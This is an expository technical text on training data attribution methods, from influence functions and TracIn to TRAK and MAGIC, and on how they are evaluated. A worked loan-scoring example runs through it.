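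Representer points divide a prediction among the training cases. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts an older theorem to networks whose final layer has a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights. If training has reached a point where the slope is zero, the final weights must equal a weighted sum of the training cases' embeddings. The output for a query is then

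f(q) = Σ αᵢ × (embedding of case i · embedding of q),

where αᵢ is the negative slope of the loss on case i with respect to the model's output, divided by 2λn.

This method requires adding a penalty to the loan model. With λ = 1/3, θ becomes 10/30 and the applicant's score is 0.4. B, D and E contribute +0.4 each, C contributes −0.8, and A and F contribute nothing because the model now fits them exactly. These contributions add up to the score, which leave-one-out changes generally don't. They also differ from the effect of removing an example, since removing C from this model would raise the score by about 0.06, not 0.8.

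The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says representer points are more numerically stable than influence functions but depend only on the last layer's representation. It also suggests the method could count as intrinsic, since it requires a penalty on the last layer. A developer who trained without this penalty would have to retrain that layer and would then be explaining a slightly different model.

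### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of removing training examples and retraining. The two matched closely for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For a convolutional network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

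Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the resulting changes with the estimates. They first used a network trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, the errors came from the influence formula rather than from approximating the Hessian.

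The estimates were mostly less accurate for larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.87 with the small convolutional network to 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50. However, a 13-layer network reached 0.73 on the CIFAR-10 photographs without weight decay and 0.63 with it. The estimates for the small network were much better for the top-ranked training images than for those lower down. Errors in the lower ranks matter less for explanation, where a user sees only the first few cases.

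On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. The influence function is probably not the only cause, because the measured effects were themselves unreliable. Training the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

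Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain the mismatch differently, dividing the gap between the estimate and full retraining into five parts. First, the formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum. Second, damping keeps the new parameters near the old ones. Third, the network had not converged, so much of the change from retraining reflects longer training. The last two parts are the errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating the inverse Hessian. In their experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

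Bae and colleagues therefore define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which includes those three features. To compute it, one adjusts the trained network's parameters to increase the loss on the chosen case, with penalties for changing the predictions on the training data and for moving far from the original parameters. The table gives Pearson correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects on test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

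| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns come from removing only 20 randomly chosen images per network. Most random images have little influence, so these correlations are probably noisier than those Basu and colleagues obtained from top-ranked images. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, but the results in the table differ widely.

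Influence functions agree closely with the PBRF, partly because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF around the approximations that influence functions make. How useful this agreement is depends on the application. To find mislabelled data, a developer only needs a score that is high for suspicious cases, and the PBRF provides one. But a lender who tells an applicant "without this earlier loan, we would have scored you higher" is making a claim about retraining, and for a deep network the estimate gives that claim little support. The loan model is convex and fully trained, so without damping its PBRF is exactly the leave-one-out change.

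### Sensitivity instead of contribution

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) connects this dispute to access. It distinguishes three settings, all of which include the training data. In the first, one also has the training algorithm and can retrain on different subsets to measure how much each case contributed to the model. In the second, one has checkpoints and can trace the effect of a case through training. In the third, one has only the final model besides the data, as when someone downloads published weights.

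In the third setting, Wei and colleagues argue, there is no clear way to "go back in time" and find out what a case contributed. One can still measure sensitivity, which is how the finished model responds to a case now. Their standard for this is further training. Starting from the final parameters θ, continue training once on all the data and once without case i, and compare the outputs for the query:

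sensitivity(i, q) = average over random seeds of [g(q, further training without i) − g(q, further training on everything)]

The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer, which had disturbed the ImageNet comparison. Averaging reduces the effect of the random order of the training cases. For a strictly convex model trained to its minimum, such as the loan model, further training and retraining give the same answer, so sensitivity equals contribution.

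Wei and colleagues then show mathematically that existing gradient methods approximate limited further training. A first-order approximation of the loss gives Grad-Dot, and a second-order one gives the influence function. They tested the approximations with small networks on four tabular datasets (concrete strength, building energy use, credit risk and income), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the language model BERT on the sentiment of film reviews. They left out 100 training cases in turn for each tabular dataset and 50 for the images and the text, and averaged over 100 random seeds. They compared the estimated and measured scores by cosine similarity.

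Grad-Dot's estimates were among the closest to the results of further training at the start, but they became less accurate as training continued. The accuracy of influence functions held up better over longer training but never reached the first-order methods' peak. DataInf, a recent method that includes an approximate Hessian, gave almost the same scores as Grad-Dot. All methods did considerably worse on images and text than on tables. For BERT, almost all the measured sensitivities were close to zero, and the gradient methods did not reproduce the one or two large exceptions well.

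In the same paper, the gradient scores had almost no correlation with the results of retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy data. This supports the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, even for small networks on tabular data. A gradient score from a downloaded network therefore should not be presented as evidence of which training cases shaped the model.

The choice of standard remains somewhat open because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, too little further training may not reveal a measurable effect, and the results of too much may no longer describe the original model. Their experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), including about 1,000 for BERT's further training, so the standard is practical for checking other methods but not for explaining individual predictions. They found that 10 or 20 seeds would give most of the benefit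 of 100.

### From one prediction to the whole dataset

Influence scores for a single prediction can reveal a fault in the dataset. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a hospital would readmit them. They had deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children, and three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes on children. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a child.

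To rank training cases by their effect on the model as a whole, one can add up their influence over many queries. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this joint influence:

influence(i, all queries) = Σ influence(i, q), summed over the queries q

The sum costs little more than a single query, because one can add the query gradients first and apply the inverse Hessian once.

However, the result depends on which output is summed. Suppose the lender has two later applicants, at x = 1.2 and x = −1.2. Removing C raises the first score by 0.060 and lowers the second by the same amount, so the changes cancel and C appears to have no influence. Summing changes in loss avoids this problem. If the first loan went well and the second badly, removing C lowers the total loss by 0.131, which makes C the most harmful case in the data, while removing D raises it by 0.067. But if the second loan also went well, as C's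 did, removing C raises the total loss by 0.111, so C is helpful. A global ranking therefore depends on the chosen queries, and a case that helps one group of applicants but harms another can end up near the middle.

Self-influence, the influence of a training case on its own loss, requires no separate queries. By the first-order estimate, removing C would raise the loss on C by 0.13, while removing D would raise the loss on D by 0.03, and the effect is smaller for the other cases. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then used self-influence to find the errors. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

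Adding up the influences of individual training cases is less reliable. Removing B, D and E one at a time lowers the original applicant's score by a total of 0.086, but removing all three together lowers it by 0.113, because when only one is removed, the other two partly make up for it. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a group of related cases is generally greater than the sum of its members' influences. A ranking of single cases can therefore miss a large group of near-duplicates that matter only together.

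### Language models

For a language model, the training cases are passages of text, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Current methods compress the gradients and simplify the Hessian. K-FAC, for example, treats the model's layers separately and represents each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the passages found in this way are relevant. They trained GPT-2-type models, the largest on 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each grammatical pattern or fact, they trained a second model without the sentences that contained it. They kept the test items that only the full model got right, since it had presumably learned these from the removed sentences. To isolate the pattern, they ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced a correct test sentence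 than an incorrect one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

The share reached 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35 per cent for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity was the weakest. A standard keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other tasks.

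A low share does not necessarily mean that the scores are wrong. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but Sindlinger and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to how they normalised the scores, which gave extra weight to names in very short sentences.

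Removing the highlighted sentences is a more direct test. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applied it to 15 grammatical patterns, removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself. Sindlinger and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. The scores therefore contained some information about what the models had learned from, though these models had trained on 100 million tokens or fewer.

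Evidence from larger models is more limited. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Passages supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, then repeated the training without the most influential texts. Removing a small share of the texts barely changed performance, which the paper attributes to the small contribution of any one text in a large dataset. Even the top-ranked passage in an explanation may therefore have made almost no difference to the output.

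Checking the scores can also take a lot of computation. The retraining needed to validate the scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 GPU-hours, while Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 for their whole project, including failed runs.

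## Estimating influence from training checkpoints or repeated training

Besides using retraining to check scores computed from the finished model, a developer who controls the training can compute influence scores from the training itself. One way is tracing, which follows the model through its training run and credits each training case with the improvement it produced on the query. The other is to train more models on different subsets of the data and compare their outputs.

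### Tracing the training run

TracIn, a method by Pruthi and colleagues, starts from the total fall in the loss on the query between the first training step and the last. The training data caused all of that fall, so the task is to divide it up. If each step used a single training case, the change in loss at that step would belong to that case, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in their survey. Real training uses batches of many cases, and TracIn divides each step among them with a first-order approximation:

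credit to case i at one step ≈ (η / batch size) × ∇L(i, θ) · ∇L(q, θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The dot product is positive when a parameter change that lowers the loss on case i also lowers the loss on the query.

Adding up this credit over every step requires the parameters at each step and a record of which cases were in each batch. Pruthi and colleagues also proposed a more practical version, TracInCP, which uses a few checkpoints and scores every training case at each one:

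TracInCP(i, q) = Σ ηₜ × ∇L(i, θₜ) · ∇L(q, θₜ), summed over the checkpoints t

TracInCP also removes an arbitrary effect of batching. The original TracIn can give two identical training cases very different scores if they fall into different batches, even though they were equally useful.

We can calculate the products for the loan model at the start of training (θ = 0) and at the end (θ = 0.357). We use half the squared error as the loss, which doesn't change the fitted θ, and assume the new applicant's loan would go well, so the target is +1. The gradient for a case is −x × (outcome − θx). At θ = 0, the gradient is −3 for F and −1.2 for the applicant, so F contributes 3.6η to the query's improvement. At the fitted θ, the gradient is +0.214 for F and −0.686 for the applicant, so F contributes −0.15η.

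| Case | Contribution at θ = 0 | Contribution at the fitted θ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.60η | −0.15η | +3.45η |
| B | +2.40η | +0.39η | +2.79η |
| C | −1.20η | −0.93η | −2.13η |
| D | +1.20η | +0.44η | +1.64η |
| E | +2.40η | +0.39η | +2.79η |
| F | +3.60η | −0.15η | +3.45η |

A developer who had only the last checkpoint would call F an opponent of the approval, while one who had only the first would rank F equal with A as its strongest proponent. The sum over checkpoints also makes F a proponent, yet leave-one-out retraining showed that the applicant's score rises slightly without F. These results are consistent because F caused much of θ's increase from zero, but the other loans would have produced that increase without it.

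Total credit also depends on the length of training. Suppose η is 0.01 and every step uses all six loans. After 15 steps, θ is within one per cent of its final value and F's total credit is positive. Each later step lowers that total by about 0.0015, and after 75 steps it is negative, although θ stopped changing long before.

HyDRA, by Chen and colleagues, uses the training run to estimate leave-one-out influence instead. For each training case it tracks h, the amount by which the parameters would differ if that case had slightly more weight. For F in the loan model, each step updates h as follows:

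new h = (1 − 28η) × old h − η × gradient of F

The number 28 is the curvature of the loss. With η at 0.01, only 72 per cent of any earlier effect remains after each step, so F's large early effect soon fades. The value of h settles at −0.0077, so removing F would raise the applicant's score by about 0.009, the same estimate the influence function gave. TracIn does not shrink earlier effects in this way, so its total for F can have the opposite sign.

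For a deep network, the curvature term slows HyDRA down by a factor of about 1,000, so Chen and colleagues offer a fast version without it and prove a bound on the error under mild assumptions. In this version, only weight decay can make early effects fade, and the method is almost the same as TracIn, except that it uses the query's final gradient throughout. At the two points in the table, the fast version would give F a total of +1.91η, again the opposite sign to leave-one-out.

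### Training on subsets

Feldman and Zhang proposed downsampling, which trains K models on random subsets of the data and compares the average output of the models trained with case i to the average output of those trained without it. They suggest using 70 per cent of the data in each subset, and they trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-10. Every run provides information about every case, whereas a leave-one-out run covers only one. Because the outputs are averaged across models, the result describes a case's effect on the training procedure in general rather than on one particular model.

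Data Shapley takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Ghorbani and Zou treat the n training cases as the players. Here v(S) is the output, or some measure of performance, of a model trained on subset S. For each subset size from 0 to n − 1, the method averages the change v(S with i) − v(S) over all subsets S of that size that exclude case i. The Shapley value of i is the average of these n averages.

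Datamodels, by Ilyas and colleagues, turn the problem into a regression. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method, it trains many models on random subsets and then fits a linear formula that predicts the output for one query from the list of included cases:

predicted output = β₀ + Σ βᵢ × (1 if case i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient βᵢ is the influence of case i. With only six loans, we can compute all these quantities exactly. The table shows how much including each loan raises the applicant's score, so the leave-one-out values have the opposite signs to those given earlier for removal. The downsampling column uses all 20 subsets of three loans, and the Shapley column assumes a score of 0 for a model with no data.

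| Case | Leave-one-out | Downsampling, three loans | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| B | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| D | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| E | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| F | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

The effects are roughly twice as large or more when the models train on three loans, because each loan then has fewer others to compete with. A datamodel fitted to the same 20 models would rank the loans in the same order as downsampling. With a random sample of subsets, the two rankings can differ because the regression also adjusts for which other loans are in each subset.

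F's value changes sign again in the last column because Data Shapley gives very small datasets as much weight as large ones, and a model trained on F alone would approve the applicant. The Shapley values add up to the applicant's score of 0.43, which makes them suitable for dividing credit among the people who supplied the data. They are less suitable for showing the applicant what would have happened without F, because the lender would never have trained a model on one or two loans.

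An exact Shapley calculation requires a model for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n training cases. Ghorbani and Zou's approximation adds the cases one at a time in a random sequence, retrains after each addition, and repeats this with new sequences until the averages settle. That usually takes on the order of n sequences, and therefore n² training runs. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, Jia and colleagues found an exact formula that requires no retraining, and they suggest applying it to a deep network's embeddings. The values then describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, which may use the training data differently from the network.

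### TRAK, a combination of gradients and retraining

TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel), by Park and colleagues, trains several models, but far fewer than a datamodel needs. It replaces each network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters that uses the gradients as input features. It then multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to shorten them from perhaps millions of numbers to a few thousand, estimates influence in this smaller space, and averages the estimates over the models. Zhang and colleagues train each model on a random half of the data when they use TRAK.

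The method therefore needs the training procedure, the data and white-box access to the resulting models. It also depends on the linear approximation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives the intuition that this approximation is accurate enough to change the optimisation problem only slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, in Park and colleagues' work, TRAK matched the quality of datamodels with much less computation, though the later comparisons below are less favourable.

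### Assumptions, time and storage

Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey compares seven methods by their assumptions and by how their computational requirements grow. In the table, n is the number of training cases, p the number of parameters, T the number of training steps and K the number of downsampled models.

| Method | Assumptions | Time for the first query | Time for each further query | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
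| Leave-one-out | None about the type of model | nT | n | np |
| Downsampling | None about the type of model | KT | K | Kp |
| Data Shapley (exact) | None about the type of model | 2ⁿT | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿp |
| Influence functions | Differentiable and convex; training has converged | np | np | None |
| Representer points | Differentiable loss, convex and linear in the layer analysed; training has converged | n | n | None |
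| TracIn | Differentiable; formula tied to the optimiser | npT | npT | pT |
| HyDRA | Differentiable; formula tied to the optimiser | npT | np | pT + np |

These are worst cases, and the time columns use different units. For the retraining methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd count a whole training step as one operation, but for the gradient methods they count the work for each parameter. So the table can't show which family is faster for a given model.

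A hypothetical lender with 10,000 past loans and a million-parameter network can illustrate the comparison. The network takes up 4 megabytes and trains in ten minutes, going through the data 20 times.

Leave-one-out influence requires 10,001 training runs, which take about 69 days. If the lender keeps the models for later queries, they fill 40 gigabytes. Downsampling with 2,000 models, each trained on 70 per cent of the loans, takes just under ten days and 8 gigabytes. Approximating the Shapley values with n² runs, each on half the loans on average, would take about 950 years.

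TracInCP with ten checkpoints needs 40 megabytes of storage. It computes 100,000 training gradients for each query, half as many as the training run did, so each explanation takes roughly five minutes. Training all the downsampled models takes as long as 2,800 of these explanations, but those models can then answer further queries with almost no computation. The lender could store the training gradients to avoid recomputing them, but they would fill 400 gigabytes. HyDRA keeps one vector of a million numbers per loan, 40 gigabytes in all, and can then score a new query with 10,000 dot products.

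### What the finished model can miss

Checkpoints take up extra storage, so they should provide information that the final parameters don't. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested this by planting training data whose effect they knew. They took 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and added 150 images of handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane". Networks trained with the zeros always classified new zeros as "airplane", while networks trained without them assigned new zeros to the two classes almost at random, so the planted images were clearly responsible.

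For each of 30 networks, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked a new image of a zero and measured how highly each method ranked the planted images. TracInCP did best, and both it and TracIn did much better than influence functions and representer points, in some cases by a factor of ten. However, none of the methods consistently ranked planted images among the five most influential, and influence functions ranked images of frogs highest.

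The cause is the size of the gradients. The networks learned the zeros so easily that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude smaller than the loss on the photographs. A training case with a tiny loss has a tiny gradient, so all four methods give it a low score. Final-model methods use gradients only from the end of training, whereas checkpoints can also capture the earlier stage, when the network was still learning the zeros and their gradients were large.

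To fix this, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide every gradient by its length, as cosine similarity does. The change improved the ranking measure by up to 25 times, and every method's top five images then consistently came from the planted set. TracInCP with this change, which they call gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), did best. They also tested the change on ordinary photographs by removing the highest-ranked training images and retraining. Removing images according to the adjusted rankings raised the error rate on the chosen test image at least as much as using the original rankings did.

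The experiment is good evidence that checkpoints help find a group of similar cases that the model learned early. It is weaker evidence that TracIn measures how much each case matters, because dividing each gradient by its length discards its size. In the loan model, this would leave only each gradient's sign. A and F would then score zero over the two points in the table, which happens to be closer to their leave-one-out influence than the original sums were.

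Some published comparisons report results for "TracIn" but provide little evidence about tracing influence through training. Zhang and colleagues and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) both compute TracIn from the last checkpoint alone. This measures gradient similarity in the finished model and can't recover anything that happened earlier in training.

### Predicting the results of retraining

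Evaluators can plant data to test whether a method finds a known cause. They can also use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, to test whether influence scores predict what happens when the training data changes. To compute it, the evaluator draws many random subsets of the data and trains models on each. For each subset, the evaluator predicts the output for a query by adding up the influence scores of the cases in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order.

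Across all 20 subsets of three loans, for the one applicant, the LDS is 0.96 for the influence-function estimates and 0.60 for the sums from the two-checkpoint table. The checkpoint sums predict that a model trained on A, B and F would do best for this applicant, but the model trained on B, D and E gives the highest score.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence of each training case through the entire run without approximating the curvature. It starts from the query's output and works backwards, whereas HyDRA follows each training case forwards. At each step, MAGIC loads the saved state and batch, calculates how the weight of each case in the batch affected the final output through that step, and carries the remaining sensitivity back to the step before. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, with a random one per cent of the images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared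 with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution. They tested GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, scored 0.387. EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC influence method, scored 0.257 from the final checkpoint, and TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients, scored 0.184. Methods that used more information from the training run scored higher.

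MAGIC's lead depends partly on the question being asked. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so each retrained model differs from the original only in the missing cases. They call this single-model attribution. TRAK predicts the average result of training over random starts, so it can't predict details specific to one start. Single-model attribution is arguably the right choice for someone asking about the model that actually made the decision. MAGIC's accuracy also declines as the share of cases removed grows towards 20 per cent, because it extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

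Random variation also lowers the score itself, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show. If λ is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the evaluator averages R training runs per subset, then for ordinary (Pearson) correlation

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

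They estimate λ at 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, so even a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, λ is only 0.39. Their EK-FAC score there, with influence scores averaged over ten models and outputs over five runs per subset, is 0.464, compared with Quirke and colleagues' 0.257. So scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same subsets, number of runs and number of models.

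These checks take a lot of computation. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 alone. They can reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs by estimating the random variation and correcting for it.

A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the first few examples shown to a user will make sense. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each fact had only one, but found under 10 per cent of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent. TracIn and SOURCE stayed below 35 per cent throughout, while a keyword search did well because the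 function names were unusual.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the usual loss, which multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. The words the model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, which is the same problem that hid the handwritten zeros. When they removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. These results suggest that the choice of loss can matter as much as the choice between checkpoints and the final model.

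### What to decide before training

A developer who may later want to trace a model's predictions to its training data has to save checkpoints during training, along with the learning rate at each one. A few well-chosen checkpoints can be enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd report in their survey that checkpoints from periods when the query's loss changed a lot generally worked better than a larger number saved at regular intervals. Since future queries are unknown during training, it is safer to save more checkpoints and select from them later.

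The original TracIn and HyDRA also need a log of which cases were in each batch, but TracInCP doesn't. TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, although many developers use momentum or adaptive methods such as Adam. HyDRA can account for momentum.

MAGIC requires the most preparation. The developer must be able to reproduce the run exactly, so they must fix the initial parameters and data order, and save the optimiser's state as well as the parameters. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight of a case has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that finding a suitable variation can take work. Their simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. Explaining one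 prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Retraining on subsets requires no checkpoints, so a developer can choose it after training the model. It requires the exact training data, code and settings, and enough computing power to train many models. If the developer has deleted some of the data or changed the code, the new models no longer show how the original procedure would have responded to training on the subsets.

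Outsiders usually have none of these records. Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so others can trace their own fine-tuning of these models but not the original training.

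## What remains possible when the model or its training data is closed

What outsiders can learn about a model depends on how much its developer discloses. Zhang and colleagues describe five restricted settings in which the outsider has the training data but not the trained model. The settings differ partly in whether the outsider knows the architecture family, such as transformer or residual network.

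| What the outsider has | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family and queries | GPT-3 | Train a substitute from the same family, guided by the original's outputs |
| Architecture family only | A model described only in a blog post or technical report | Train a substitute from the same family on the data alone |
| Queries only | Suno AI, a music generator | Guess an architecture and use the original's outputs as a guide |
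| Neither | A bank's internal risk system | Guess an architecture from the task and train on the data alone |
| The full configuration, but too little computing power to train | A large model before its training run | Compute scores on an untrained or only pretrained model |

The strategies in the table estimate influence. Queries are enough to retrieve similar and contrasting cases, and the final weights are enough to measure sensitivity.

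### Training a substitute

The outsider knows the original model's architecture family and guesses its detailed settings, then trains a substitute on the original's training data. The outsider computes influence scores for the substitute and treats them as estimates for the original. Zhang and colleagues use TRAK to compute the scores.

An outsider who can query the original can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The loss has two parts:

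loss = α × T² × (gap between the student's and teacher's softened outputs) + (1 − α) × ordinary loss on the recorded labels

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The temperature T divides the models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the less likely classes. Zhang and colleagues set T to 2, and α to 0.99 for images and 0.9 for music and text.

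Matching the teacher's outputs doesn't guarantee matching influence. Suppose a student learns only from the lender's scores for the six past loans and gets θ = 0.357, the same value as the lender's model. Removing C, or any other loan, leaves the student's θ unchanged because the other five scores lie on the same straight line. Giving the recorded outcomes 1 per cent of the weight in training would restore the ranking of the loans by influence, though C's effect would be only a hundredth of its effect on the lender's model.

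### How well substitutes predict the original

Zhang and colleagues tested the strategy on three original models: ResNet-9, trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs; Music Transformer, trained on 5,000 samples of piano music; and GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 samples of Wikipedia text. They judged each substitute by its linear datamodeling score (LDS), which here measures how well the substitute's influence scores predict the results of retraining the original on 50 random subsets of the data.

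| Original | Substitute | Parameters relative to original | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| | Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
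| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. TinyResNet, with 1.5 per cent of the original model's parameters, did twice as well as ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many as the original. Distillation brought the substitutes' outputs closer to the original's but never changed the LDS by more than 0.03.

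However, "same family" is a less precise guide than this conclusion suggests. ResNet-18 is a residual network, but it did worse than a plain convolutional network. The nine-layer Music Transformer lost more than a third of the score. An outsider who knew only that the original was "a residual network" or "a transformer" could easily have picked either of these.

A small mismatch can reverse an explanation. Suppose an outsider wrongly guesses that the lender's model includes a constant, so that the score is a + θx. Fitting this to the six loans gives a = 0.333 and θ = 0.357. The substitute makes the same decisions as the lender's model on all six loans and on the new applicant. But removing C lowers the applicant's score by 0.16 in the substitute, whereas it raises the score by 0.06 in the lender's model. F is the most influential loan in the substitute, although it has little influence in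 the lender's model. Over the 20 subsets of three loans, the substitute's scores have an LDS of −0.38. Comparing decisions would reveal the wrong guess only if the outsider tried an applicant with x between −0.93 and 0.

A substitute model with a suitable architecture can be much smaller than the original. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) varied the width of residual networks trained on ImageNet. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with substitutes 1,000 times smaller than the original.

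They also trained language models on ten different datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less computation. Models that used 370 times less computation were unreliable on two question-answering tests. Because these experiments changed the whole training set at once, they support using a small model to judge which sources of data help a large one, but they are much weaker evidence about the influence of a single document.

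### Scores from untrained models

When training even a substitute model takes too much computation, an outsider can compute scores on a network with random weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a logistic regression and a small multilayer network on handwritten digits, and with ResNet-9 on images of cats and dogs. TRAK's scores predicted the results of retraining better than chance and helped find deliberately mislabelled images. Averaging over more random networks improved the scores. Influence functions and TracIn also beat chance but did less well than TRAK, while representer points were close to random.

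For GPT-2, scores from the pretrained model had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 for scores from the model fine-tuned on the text in question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients from an untrained model already indicate which directions would reduce the loss. In the loan model, the gradient products at θ = 0 have an LDS of 0.57, compared with 0.96 for influence functions after training.

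Scores from an untrained model can help select training data, but they can't reveal anything specific to the trained model. A measure that ranks the training cases similarly with trained and random weights fails Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test.

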